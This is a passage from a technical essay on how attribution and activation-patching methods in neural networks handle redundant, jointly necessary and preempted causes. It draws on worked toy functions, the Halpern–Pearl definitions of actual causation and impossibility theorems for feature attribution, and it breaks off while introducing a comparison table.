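Zhang and Wang explain the conflict by the methods' different goals, since GIM aims to find faithful circuits and not to estimate the effect of each component. The worked examples support this up to a point, because GIM's changes can introduce errors if single effects are the standard. For one of two copies, the true single effect is 0.003, and GIM's higher temperature moves the estimate from 0.008 to 0.047. The value at that position has a true single effect of 0.498, which the ordinary gradient gets exactly right and GIM halves. Fixing the normalisation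 also ignores a response that would occur if one patched a single component.

Different goals can't be the whole explanation, because GIM estimated single effects better than attribution patching did in their smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, the one that included AtP\*. GIM's error was 2.6% for attention heads and 31.4% for neurons, compared with 4.4% and 35.2% for attribution patching. Both comparisons had the same target, so the results must differ for another reason, such as the choice of prompts or the main comparison's focus on the five heads with the largest effects.

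It is also unclear whether Zhang and Wang tested GIM as Edin and colleagues define it. They write that they followed the public implementation, but they describe only a change to the softmax that removes the part of the gradient responsible for self-repair, which is different from raising the temperature. Taken literally, their description would give the first of the two copies a slope of 0.25 and an estimate of 1.25, nearly four times even the joint effect. It also doesn't mention fixed normalisation or halving, the two changes that mattered most in the removal study. The description may just be incomplete, but until someone compares the full method with both the single and joint effects of the same components, the results on the 12 tasks are weak evidence about GIM itself.

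### When is the joint effect the right target?

Edin and colleagues themselves doubt that a gradient should always estimate the joint effect. They think it should do so when the change being studied would alter several interacting attention scores, but should estimate the single effect when the change would alter only one. It is hard to know which case applies to a component in an early layer, because the number of paths to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth. GIM assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores, an assumption they call naive.

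In the two-copy example, this assumption fits a head whose output feeds both keys. Patching that head lowers the model's output by 0.33, and the higher temperature raises the estimate from 0.017 to 0.095. The assumption fits poorly for a head that feeds only the first key, where the estimate rises to 0.047 although the true effect is 0.003. GIM scores the second head about half as high as the first, though the first head's effect is about a hundred times larger.

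## How can a near-zero score be checked for a hidden redundant cause?

A component with a near-zero score may be irrelevant, but the score can also result from a bad estimate, cancellation or redundancy. No single score distinguishes these cases, so a researcher has to run further experiments. It makes sense to start with the experiments that take the fewest runs.

### Measuring the single effect exactly

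The first check is to patch the component alone, which takes one run of the model. If the output changes a lot, the estimate was wrong, as with Suzy's lone throw at (2, 0). If the exact effect is also near zero, a better estimator won't help.

The way the researcher measures the output can also make causes look redundant. Suppose two attention heads each add 5 to the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. If only these two answers are possible, the results are:

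| Heads active | Logit difference | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 0.99995 |
| One | 5 | 0.993 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

Measured in probability, each head's single effect is 0.007 and their joint effect is 0.5, as if either head were enough. Measured in logit difference, each single effect is 5 and the joint effect is 10, so the effects add up. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most. They warn that probabilities and log probabilities level off once the model is confident, and that accuracy doesn't change until the output crosses a threshold. The same run supplies both measures, so recording a second one takes almost no extra computation. Whether the heads count as redundant depends on what we want to explain. They are redundant causes of the model's near-certainty, but each supplies half of its preference for the right answer.

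### Testing in both directions

If the exact single effect is near zero on a suitable measure, the next check is denoising, which starts from the reference input and restores one component. In the two-input example, restoring either input raises the output from 0 to 1. The gradient at (0, 0) is also 1, so attribution patching gives the right answer for denoising in this example. Scoring every component this way takes only one more backward pass, because the activations from both runs are already available.

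For x1 × x2, where both inputs are necessary, the pattern reverses:

| Function at (1, 1), reference (0, 0) | Noising one input | Denoising one input | Gradient at (1, 1) | Gradient at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 × x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (x1 + x2) / 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An irrelevant input would score 0 in every column, so a component that has no effect when noised but a large effect when denoised is a good candidate for a redundant cause.

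Mueller extends this advice to cases without a matched pair of prompts. He suggests lowering a component's activation when it is active and raising it when it is not. A component then counts as a cause if lowering its activation weakens the behaviour or raising it produces the behaviour. A large enough artificial activation may produce behaviour that the component never causes at its normal values, but copying the value from a real prompt reduces this risk.

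Gradients can be inaccurate in the denoising direction too. In Mueller's example of two neurons that drive a third, the third is near its lower plateau when both are off. With the numbers used earlier, switching on one neuron raises the third's activation by 0.96, but the gradient predicts only 0.14. This estimate is still far larger than the noising estimate of 0.00005, and probably large enough to shortlist the neuron for exact denoising.

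Denoising can also mislead. If the two prompts differ in many ways, restoring one component rarely brings back the answer, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ only slightly. They also note that denoising can give false positives, because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model can then lower that answer's score and improve the logit difference. Checking each answer's score separately reveals this.

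Denoising can also distinguish some cases of preemption from two causes that act at once. Suppose head A supplies the answer, and head B switches on only if A fails. In the clean run B's output is 0, so copying it into the corrupted run does nothing, while copying A's output restores the answer. If both heads were active in the clean run and each was sufficient, copying either output would restore the answer.

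In practice, backup heads seldom compensate fully for the loss of the main head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so patching the main head alone would still reveal about 30% of it.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in language models

Chen and colleagues use noising and denoising to sort connections into three types of gate. Only denoising finds the connections in an OR gate. In an AND gate, all the connections are necessary, and only noising finds them. In an ADDER gate, the effects add up, and both methods find the connections.

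The first test used a tiny transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. For the OR gate, the next layer computed 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of the heads' outputs, as in the two-input example. With noising, edge attribution patching found neither head, while a greedy search and a method that learns which connections to keep each found one head. With denoising, all three methods found both heads. With an AND gate, the results for noising and denoising were swapped.

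One experiment on GPT-2 small compared removing one connection into a component with removing two. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one, whereas for ADDER gates it did much more. The AND and OR gates also fit what researchers already knew about the name task. For example, heads that continue repeated patterns needed input both from heads that detect repeated words and from heads that track the previous word. The heads that steer the model away from the repeated name received interchangeable inputs from several of these pattern-continuing heads.

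The sorting depends on where each list is cut off. If the denoising list is longer than the noising list, weak ADDER connections may appear only on the longer one and look like OR connections. Chen and colleagues compared a noising list of 100 connections with denoising lists of 60 to 140, and found the least misclassification when the lengths were about equal. Even then, an ADDER connection near the cut-off could end up on only one list by chance, so removing suspected OR connections together helps confirm them.

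Keeping the two scores separate also matters, because their sum finds redundant causes but doesn't show that they are redundant. Chen and colleagues add the noising and denoising estimates to find a complete circuit with edge attribution patching. For all three functions in the table above, this sum is 1 for each input. Half of it is 1/2, the same score that integrated gradients give, because averaging the slopes at the two ends of the path is a rough version of averaging them along the whole path.

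### When both directions miss a cause

Suppose a bottle is thick enough that it takes two stones to break it, and three people throw at once. We can represent this by:

f(x1, x2, x3) = clip(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1, 0, 1)

Here clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The actual input is (1, 1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0, 0).

| Inputs at 1 | x1 + x2 + x3 − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 2 | 1 |
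| Two | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0 | 0 |
| None | −1 | 0 |

The effect needs at least two stones, so removing one from three or adding one to none changes nothing. Both of these single-stone tests therefore give 0 for every input. The gradients are also 0 with all three stones or none, because the sum is then outside the range where the output changes.

Integrated gradients give each input a score of 1/3 here. Along the path (a, a, a), the output rises only while 3a − 1 is between 0 and 1, which is the middle third of the path. The slope with respect to each input is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. A component with a substantial integrated-gradients score but no effect in either single test is therefore worth testing in groups. Integrated gradients can also miss redundant causes, so a low score doesn't rule out redundancy.

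### Patching groups

Patching any two of the three inputs lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect that doesn't appear when they are patched one at a time. But the number of groups to test can be very large. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 17 million groups of four. Smaller components, such as neurons, are far more numerous, and the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B form about 103 million pairs. Testing all of those pairs would take about ten days for one prompt at the speed that Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured for single patches.

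Denoising can shorten the search by identifying one head that is sufficient on its own. The researcher can then keep that head switched off in the clean run and patch each of the other 143 in turn. This finds the partner of a redundant pair, whether the partner was active all along or is a backup. In the three-stone example, denoising provides no such starting point, but switching off any one input would expose the other two.

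Mueller suggests greedy search as a reasonable compromise. It permanently removes each component that seems useless when tested, so it keeps only whichever of two redundant inputs it tests last. In the three-stone example, it removes the first input and keeps the other two.

Repeating the search in different orders can reveal redundancy, because the order determines which of the interchangeable components is kept. If two heads are interchangeable, the chance that ten searches in random order all keep the same one is about 0.2%. Ten searches over 144 heads take 1,440 runs, far fewer than testing every pair. But with 100 interchangeable components, a search in random order keeps any given one only 1% of the time, since a component is kept only if it is tested last among them.

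Chen and colleagues observed this kind of instability when they repeated their searches with 30 random seeds. On the name task, greedy circuits of 100 connections differed in about 3.4 more places with noising alone than with both directions combined. Redundancy would explain this, but the order of removal can also matter for other reasons. For example, many small removals may together change how the network responds to later ones. Jointly patching the components that replace one another across searches would show whether redundancy is the cause.

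We can also patch heads in large blocks. Suppose we divide the 144 heads at random into 12 blocks of 12 and patch each block as a whole. A particular redundant pair has a 1 in 13 chance of landing in the same block, so getting them together takes an average of 13 shuffles, or 156 runs. The block's effect will then exceed the sum of its heads' individual effects, unless interactions of the opposite kind offset the difference.

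Kramár and colleagues tested block patching as an alternative to AtP\*, but they used it to look for components with large individual effects. When a block had a large effect, they patched its members one at a time. If the members were a redundant pair, patching either one alone would have no effect, and the procedure would move on to the next block.

### Overdetermination in chest X-rays

Testing many groups is practical when there are few parts. White, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, did this for image classifiers with a method called CLEAR Image. Their main test used a network that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The method works as follows:

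1. Use a generative network to make a healthy version of the same X-ray, which serves as the reference input.
2. Divide both images into matching segments.
3. Replace every combination of one to four segments with their healthy versions, and record the classifier's output each time.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the output from which segments are original and which are healthy.

For 12 segments, step 3 takes 793 runs. The whole procedure took an average of 38 seconds per X-ray.

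In one X-ray, the classifier gave a probability of 1 for the disease. Replacing either segment 4 or segment 11 alone left this unchanged, but replacing both lowered it to 0.43 and changed the classification to healthy. Testing only one segment at a time would have missed both.

White and colleagues use the regression to identify segments that are each sufficient for a probability above 0.99. They call an X-ray overdetermined if it has two or more such segments. In another X-ray, the regression gave −4.9 for the fully healthy image, a probability of about 0.007. Restoring segment 9 added 11.7, which raised the total to 6.8 and the probability to 0.999. Restoring segment 11 alone also raised the probability above 0.99. By this definition, 17% of the X-rays were overdetermined.

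That figure is less direct than the result for segments 4 and 11. Testing whether segment 9 is sufficient means replacing every other segment, but the regression uses images with at most four replacements, so for an image with a dozen segments the equation has to extrapolate well beyond its data. Running the classifier on a healthy image with one original segment restored would test the claim directly and take only one run per segment. Whether two segments are redundant also depends on which output is chosen. The regression adds up contributions before turning them into a probability, so two segments can be redundant causes of a probability above 0.99 even though their contributions add up on the underlying scale.

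White and colleagues also used artificial images with a known rule. An image counted as diseased if it contained a square inside a large ellipse and either a triangle or a small ellipse with a thin outline. When all three features are present, changing the triangle alone doesn't reveal its effect. Removing it changes nothing because the thin-outlined ellipse remains, and adding it to a healthy image changes nothing because the square is missing. In their example, CLEAR Image recovered the rule, with the probability exceeding 0.99 only when the square was present with at least one of the other two features.

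### Random subsets

For models with too many components to test every group, Kramár and colleagues describe a method called subset sampling:

1. Select each component for patching with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Patch all the selected components together and record the change in the output.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Score each component by the average change when it was patched minus the average change when it was not.

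Each run provides information about every component. Kramár and colleagues use the scores to estimate each component's effect, assuming that the effects of different components roughly add up.

A redundant cause's score differs from its single effect. In the two-input example, when x1 is in the patched set, the output falls by 1 only if x2 is also in the set, which has probability p, so the average fall is p. When x1 is not in the set, the output never falls, because x1 alone is enough to maintain it. The score of x1 is the difference, p − 0 = p, although its single effect is 0.

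Kramár and colleagues derive the general result for components that interact in pairs:

expected score = single effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with the others)

The interaction between two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects. Kramár and colleagues treat the interaction term as a bias, which is correct when the goal is to estimate single effects. For x1, however, this term makes up the whole score and is the sign of redundancy.

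Varying p makes that sign easier to recognise. When p is close to 0, nearly everything else keeps its clean value, so the score approaches the noising effect. When p is close to 1, nearly everything else has its corrupted value, so the score approaches the denoising effect. Testing values in between can also reveal causes that noising and denoising both miss.

| Example | p near 0 | Any p | p near 1 | Average over all p |
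|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 0 | p | 1 | 1/2 |
| x1 × x2 | 1 | 1 − p | 0 | 1/2 |
| (x1 + x2) / 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three stones, two needed | 0 | 2p(1 − p) | 0 | 1/3 |
| Triangle in the artificial image | 0 | p(1 − p) | 0 | 1/6 |

In the three-stone example, patching x1 matters only if exactly one of the other two is also patched, which has probability 2p(1 − p). In the artificial image, patching the triangle matters only if the thin ellipse is patched and the square is not.

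The averages in the last column are Shapley values. If each component is patched at a random time between 0 and 1, then when a given component is patched at time p, each of the others has already been patched with probability p. Averaging over all times is therefore the same as averaging over all orders, which gives the Shapley value. As before, the average doesn't distinguish the first three rows, because it is 1/2 in each. Sampling at two values of p, such as 0.1 and 0.5, does distinguish them, because as p increases the score rises for redundant inputs, falls for jointly necessary ones and stays the same for additive ones.

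The number of runs needed depends on how much the output varies between subsets. If the changes in output have a standard deviation of 1, then 400 runs at p = 0.5 give each score a standard error of about 0.1. This is enough to detect a redundant pair whose members score 0.5, and the same runs cover all 144 heads.

This check is harder in real networks, where the behaviour may also need other components. If it needs ten others, all ten keep their clean values in only about one run in a thousand at p = 0.5, so the behaviour is nearly always gone whatever happens to the redundant pair. A smaller p avoids this but weakens the signal, especially in large groups. With five interchangeable causes, patching one matters only if the other four are also patched, so its score is p⁴, or 0.0001 at p = 0.1. It helps to keep components already known to matter at their clean values and sample only from the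 rest.

Kramár and colleagues use a similar method to check for causes that AtP\* has missed. They set aside the 1,024 components that it ranks highest and use random subsets of the others to estimate how large any single remaining effect could be. For each remaining component, they run a statistical test of whether the data rule out an effect of size θ or more. The bound is the smallest θ that they can rule out for every component, and they report it at confidence levels from 90% to 99.9%. In a test with one pair of prompts, they located the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, across many prompts and with no large effect to find, the bound kept falling as they took more samples.

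This bound concerns single effects, so a low value gives only limited reassurance about redundancy. Suppose p is 0.1 and two redundant components have a joint effect of 1. Each scores 0.1 however many samples we take, and the bound levels off slightly above that. For a redundant pair, we can divide the bound by p to see how large a joint effect could remain, provided no opposite interactions offset it. A bound of 0.02 would allow a joint effect of 0.2. For three interchangeable components, we divide by p², so the same bound would allow a joint effect of 2.

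If a component has a clear subset-sampling score but no effect when patched alone, the recorded runs can also help find its partner. In the two-input example, among the runs that patched x1, the output fell every time x2 was also patched and never otherwise. At p = 0.5, about 100 of 400 runs would patch both inputs, enough to make the pattern obvious. At p = 0.1, only about four would, so the researcher would need more samples or a direct test of the suspected pair.

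## Do the corrected scores identify actual causes?

Patching shows which changes alter the output. To say which inputs or components caused it, we also need a definition of an actual cause, a cause of a particular outcome. Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed one in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015.

### Redundant causes under the Halpern–Pearl definitions

All three versions have the same outline. As Halpern sets it out, a set of variables with their present values is an actual cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

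1. The variables have those values, and the effect occurred.
2. Changing the variables would prevent the effect under some contingency, that is, while we hold certain other variables at chosen values.
3. No smaller set meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ over which contingencies the second condition allows. In the two earlier versions, we may hold other variables at values they did not actually have. To avoid counting variables that are not causes, these versions add a requirement. When the cause keeps its actual value, the effect must still occur under the contingency, even if we return variables between the cause and the effect to their actual values. In the 2015 version, we may only hold other variables at their actual values, so the extra requirement is unnecessary.

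In the two-input example, let the effect be an output of 1, and let each input be either 1 or its reference value of 0. Under the earlier versions, x1 is a cause because, with x2 held at 0, the output is 1 with x1 and 0 without it. The same argument makes x2 a cause. Under the 2015 version, we can only hold x2 at 1, where removing x1 doesn't change the output. Removing both inputs lowers the output to 0, so the pair is the cause and each input is part of it. Halpern works through the same case with two people who vote for a measure that needs only one vote.

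Both arguments correspond to experiments on a network. Holding x2 at 0 while switching x1 is the denoising test, and looking for the smallest set whose removal changes the output is group patching.

For x1 × x2 at (1, 1), removing either input alone lowers the output to 0, so each input is a cause under every version. Halpern sees a case for the earlier versions, under which each redundant input is a cause, and for the modified (2015) version, which distinguishes redundancy from joint necessity. The modified version seems more useful for interpreting networks because it still identifies both redundant inputs, as parts of a cause, and also shows that they are redundant. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two, so it adds no inputs that they exclude.

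### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions give a yes or no, while attribution methods give numbers. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend the 2001 definition to a number between 0 and 1:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the effect depends on that cause. Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each vote for the winner is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

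With n redundant causes, the effect depends on any one of them only after we switch off the other n − 1, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/n. Integrated gradients also give each of n equal redundant inputs 1/n, but the two measures differ in other cases, so integrated gradients do not measure responsibility in general. In the table, each input is either at its present value or at 0.

| Function | Present values | Responsibility | Integrated gradients |
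|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) | (1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x1 × x2 | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(1, x1 + x2) | (2, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| clip(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| x3 + x1 × x2 − x1 × x2 × x3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |

Integrated gradients add up to the change in output, but degrees of responsibility have no fixed total and add up to 2 in the second row. The totals agree in the first row only because each of n redundant causes happens to need n − 1 changes.

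The last row computes "x3, or both x1 and x2". Removing x3 together with either of the others lowers the output to 0, so every input is one change away from being decisive. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains a limitation of the degree of responsibility: it depends on the size of the smallest set of changes and ignores how many such sets exist. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with the same structure, in which one player belongs to both of the smallest responsible groups but gets no more responsibility than the others. Integrated gradients, which equal the Shapley values here, give x3 more than x1 or x2.

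Unequal inputs can cause a more serious mismatch. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. Suppose a network's output rises steeply from 0 to 1 as the total passes the lethal amount. On the straight path from zero, the output always has the same slope with respect to both inputs, so integrated gradients divide the credit in proportion to the amounts, wherever the threshold lies.

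| Lethal amount | Responsibility of A (100 kg) and B (60 kg) | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 1, 1 | 0.625, 0.375 |
| 80 kg | 1, 0 | 0.625, 0.375 |
| 50 kg | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.625, 0.375 |

Both companies are necessary when the threshold is 120 kilograms, only A matters at 80, and either is enough at 50. The integrated-gradients scores are the same in all three cases, so at 80 kilograms a company that made no difference still gets more than a third of the credit.

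Even that verdict on B assumes that A would otherwise have dumped nothing. Halpern points out that if A could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, B becomes a cause under the earlier versions, because its 60 kilograms would then determine whether the fish died. B's degree of responsibility rises from 0 to 1/2, although nothing in the actual river has changed.

Researchers already use responsibility as an attribution score. According to *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), the DC-CAUSAL method ranks the regions of an image by their responsibility for its classification. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that one can calculate responsibility without access to a classifier's internals. A generalised version in *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) can give two but-for causes different strengths,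 for example when changes to one feature switch the label less often than changes to the other.

### A blocked backup and two equal causes

Calculating a score without looking inside the network has a price when one cause preempts another. Consider two networks:

- Network A computes x1 + b, where b = x2 × (1 − x1).
- Network B computes 1 − (1 − x1) × (1 − x2).

In network A, x1 produces the output directly and blocks a backup, b, so b is 0 at (1, 1). This corresponds to Suzy's stone arriving first, and b corresponds to Halpern's variable for whether Billy's stone hits the intact bottle. In network B, the two inputs play identical roles, as when both stones strike at once.

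Multiplying out the brackets shows that both networks compute x1 + x2 − x1 × x2. At a point (a, a) on the straight path from (0, 0), the slope with respect to either input is 1 − a, which averages 1/2 along the path. Integrated gradients therefore gives each input a score of 1/2 in both networks.

The two networks have different actual causes. In network A, if we freeze b at its actual value of 0 and remove x1, the output falls to 0, so x1 is a cause under the 2015 version. Removing x2 while x1 is present never changes the output, whatever we freeze, so x2 isn't even part of a cause. In network B, the two inputs are a cause only as a pair.

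The problem extends to every method whose scores depend only on the function from inputs to output, including Shapley values and exact patching of the inputs, in either direction and in groups of any size. Such a method must give both networks the same scores, but correct scores would differ between x1 and x2 in network A and be equal in network B. Breaking the tie in favour of x1 wouldn't help, because the same function can be written as x2 + x1 × (1 − x2), which makes x1 the backup. Implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues require of an attribution method, therefore rules out a correct answer here.

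### Scoring the internal nodes

We can tell the two networks apart by scoring the nodes next to the output instead of scoring the inputs. In network A, the direct connection from x1 changes from 0 to 1 between the reference run and the actual run, while the backup b is 0 in both. The output has a slope of 1 with respect to each, so the direct connection scores 1 and b scores 0. In network B, the factors 1 − x1 and 1 − x2 both fall from 1 to 0, and each scores 1/2.

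Passing the backup's score on to the inputs loses this information. Along the path, x2 contributes 1/2 to b and x1 contributes −1/2, because x1 suppresses b. These contributions correctly add up to 0. But including x1's direct contribution of 1 gives x1 a total of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and x2 a total of 1/2, the same scores as in network B.

Patching x1 while holding b at its clean value is an exact test that needs one run. The output falls from 1 to 0, while the same test on x2 leaves it at 1. Holding b at its clean value is the contingency that the 2015 definition uses. GradDrop, the part of AtP\* that leaves out one layer at a time, makes a similar calculation. When it drops the layer that contains b, the slope is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. AtP\* can therefore rank Suzy above Billy in this example, which exact patching of single inputs cannot do.

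One difficulty is that keeping the backup head inactive may put the network in an unnatural state. Chockler and Halpern raise the same worry about Suzy and Billy, since the contingency requires Billy to throw accurately at an intact bottle and miss. If we allow this, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1. If we rule it out as unreasonable, we have to imagine that Billy doesn't throw, and her degree is 1/2. A backup head that stays inactive after the main head has failed is a comparable case, and later layers may never have received such activations in training.

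The other difficulty is choosing the variables. Halpern shows with a forest fire that adding variables for how an effect came about can change the verdict. Lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start the fire. If the model has separate variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", then freezing the first two at 0 makes each of the two a cause by itself. A network with the same structure computes:

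x1 × (1 − x2) + x2 × (1 − x1) + x1 × x2

This is the same function again, with a third verdict. Halpern regards this sensitivity to the choice of variables as a feature, because including the extra variables suggests that we care about the mechanism. A trained network's arithmetic is fixed, which leaves less room for choice than a forest fire does. But a researcher still decides whether the variables are neurons, attention heads or directions in the activations, and a verdict about heads may not hold for neurons.

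### Searching for actual causes directly

One could skip the scores and search for sets that meet the definition. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* does this for networks with true-or-false inputs, using the 2015 version of the definition and a causal model of how the inputs depend on one another. Each variable can be changed, frozen at its actual value or left to follow its equation, so 28 variables allow 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations. By bounding the output for many combinations at once, the algorithm found every minimal cause for models of that size within three minutes per prediction.

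In its experiments, 68.7% of predictions had more than one minimal cause, so reporting just one would often have left out an alternative explanation. In a case study on food assistance in the United States, ignoring dependencies among the inputs more than doubled the median number of reported causes.

This calculation uses the network only as a function from inputs to prediction, so the search can't tell network A from network B. It can detect preemption among the inputs where its causal model describes the mechanism. Extending the search to the inside of a language model would be far harder, because the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone allow about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations.

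### What question does the reference input set?

Under Halpern and Pearl's definitions, a variable can count as a cause if at least one alternative value would change the outcome. An attribution method compares the present value with only one alternative, the reference value, and choosing a different reference value can make a redundant cause necessary.

In the two-input example, replacing x1 by 0 leaves the output at 1, but replacing it by −1 gives min(1, −1 + 1) = 0. With a reference of (−1, −1), each input therefore has a single effect of 1 and is a but-for cause, even though neither the network nor the input values have changed. Pixels usually can't be negative, but activations inside a network often can. Mueller notes that researchers generally don't consider it principled to set an activation to zero unless zero is its default value.

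Whether a component counts as a cause therefore depends on the reference. If we ask why the model answered "Rome" rather than "Paris", a component that only recognises English sentences isn't a cause, but it might be one if the reference is random words.

A comparison with a reference can also conflict with the formal definition when effects cancel. In the network that outputs x + m, where m = −x, the output is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so integrated gradients give x a score of 0. But setting x to 0 while holding m at −1 changes the output, so x = 1 is a cause of the output being 0 under all three versions of the definition.

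Halpern discusses a case with this structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The antidote counts as a cause of survival under every version of the definition, though it only undid a threat it had provoked. Halpern agrees that this sounds wrong, and suggests excluding contingencies that are less normal than what happened, such as the assassin adding poison without the antidote. Here the score of 0 is closer to ordinary judgement than the unamended definition is.

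All of this concerns the causes of a prediction. Sarpong and Commey warn against inferring anything about causes in the world from attribution scores. They include "feature i caused the prediction" among the claims that need strong assumptions about how the data arose. The warning seems too strong for that claim, because we can intervene on the network directly without knowing how its data arose. It is right for claims about the phenomenon the network models, which do need such assumptions. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tries to supply them by building known causal links among the inputs into the calculation. On simulated and real data from single cells, it recovered the proteins that drove a response better than the other methods tested.

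### What happens below a cut-off

Dilution can drop redundant causes from a list that keeps only the scores above some level. Suppose the output is:

min(1, x1 + x2 + … + x10) + 0.2 × y

Ten redundant inputs and an eleventh input, y, all equal 1, and all reference values are 0. The redundant inputs share a credit of 1, so each scores 0.1, while y scores 0.2. A cut-off at 0.15 keeps y and discards the other ten, although together they contribute 1 of the total output of 1.2.

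If the effect to explain is an output of at least 1, and inputs can only be 0 or 1, then y isn't a cause of it. When any of the ten other inputs is on, the output reaches 1 without y, and when all ten are off, y raises the output only to 0.2. The list would then include y, which is not a cause, and omit the ten inputs that are.

Degrees of responsibility are just as diluted, with each of the ten causes getting 1/10. But y has a degree of 0 and every cause has a degree above 0, so a low enough cut-off picks out all the causes and nothing else. No cut-off does this reliably for integrated gradients. In network A, the blocked backup's input scores 1/2 without being a cause. In the earlier function min(1, 2 × x1 + ReLU(2 × x2 − 1)), the redundant input x2 scores 0 even though it is a cause.

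### Impossibility results

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such failures affect the whole class of complete and linear methods. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two functions equal the sums of its scores for each. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value. For model classes as rich as neural networks, they can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

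A function with one input shows how this can happen. Completeness requires the input's score to equal the change in output between the reference value and the present value, whatever the function does in between. All three functions below rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2.

| Function | Score at x = 2 | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, x) | 1 | 0 |
| x / 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 × x − 3 × ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | −1 |

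Suppose someone wants to know whether a small increase in x would raise the output. The correct answers for the three functions are no, yes and no, but any rule based on the score must treat them alike. If the rule answers "yes" 70% of the time for the second function, where that is correct, it also answers "yes" 70% of the time for the third, where it is wrong. Adding inputs doesn't help if their contributions are simply added to that of x, because linearity leaves the score of x unchanged.

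The gradient is correct on this question in every row, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it is not complete. But it is wrong about the effect of removing x, which lowers the output by 1 each time. The complete score gives that effect exactly. This is why Bilodeau and colleagues stress that users should define the task concretely first. They then recommend evaluating the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs, which can outperform more complex attribution methods.

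The same reasoning applies to redundancy, since integrated gradients can give two inputs 1/2 each whether they are redundant, additive or jointly necessary. However, the theorem establishes only that such failures can happen, not how often they happen in trained networks. A score that fails in the worst case may still be informative about most components of a real model.

Scoring groups of inputs avoids part of the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for grouped attributions. In the two-input example, we could give x1 and x2 scores of 0 and the pair a score of 1. We would then predict the effect of any removal by adding the scores of every input and group it removes completely. These predictions are correct for removing either input alone and for removing both. The scores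 also resemble the 2015 definition's verdict that the pair is the cause. However, it is difficult to find the right groups among thousands of components.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a different kind of redundancy. If two inputs nearly always agree in the training data, one network may learn to rely on the first input, and another, equally accurate network may learn to rely on the second. A faithful ranking of the inputs then differs between the networks. That instability matters to someone who wants to learn about the data, but for someone explaining one particular network, it correctly reflects a difference between the networks.

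### Scores as a filter before interventions

Even with these limits, scores could still help researchers choose which interventions to try first. False positives matter less for this purpose because the interventions can rule them out. In network A, integrated gradients would shortlist both inputs, and patching each while holding the backup fixed would then rule out x2. The impossibility theorem doesn't preclude this use either, since a filter only has to work well on the networks people study. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the tests of AtP\* against exact patching don't show that it works for redundant groups, because they counted only the effects of individual components as true effects.

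The reply is weaker against false negatives. In the example with ten redundant inputs, a cut-off at 0.15 removes them all before any experiment begins. Finding redundant causes requires both a score that can give them credit and a follow-up test other than patching one input at a time, such as denoising or patching in groups.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features. The scores explain a separate classifier, called a probe, but the interventions measure effects on the language model's own behaviour. One intervention sets a feature to zero, and another adds a fixed amount to it at every position in the text. Adding to a feature can reveal a sufficient cause that setting it to zero misses. The comparison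 run also passes through the autoencoder, so that errors in rewriting the activations don't count as effects of the feature.

### The methods compared

The table applies the main methods to five cases, always with a reference of 0:

- The sole saturated cause is x in min(1, x) at x = 2.
- The redundant causes are x1 and x2 in min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1).
- The conjunction is x1 × x2 at (1, 1).
- The preempted backup is network A at (1, 1), with scores for x1 and x2.
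- The cancellation is x + m at x = 1, where m = −x, with a score for x.

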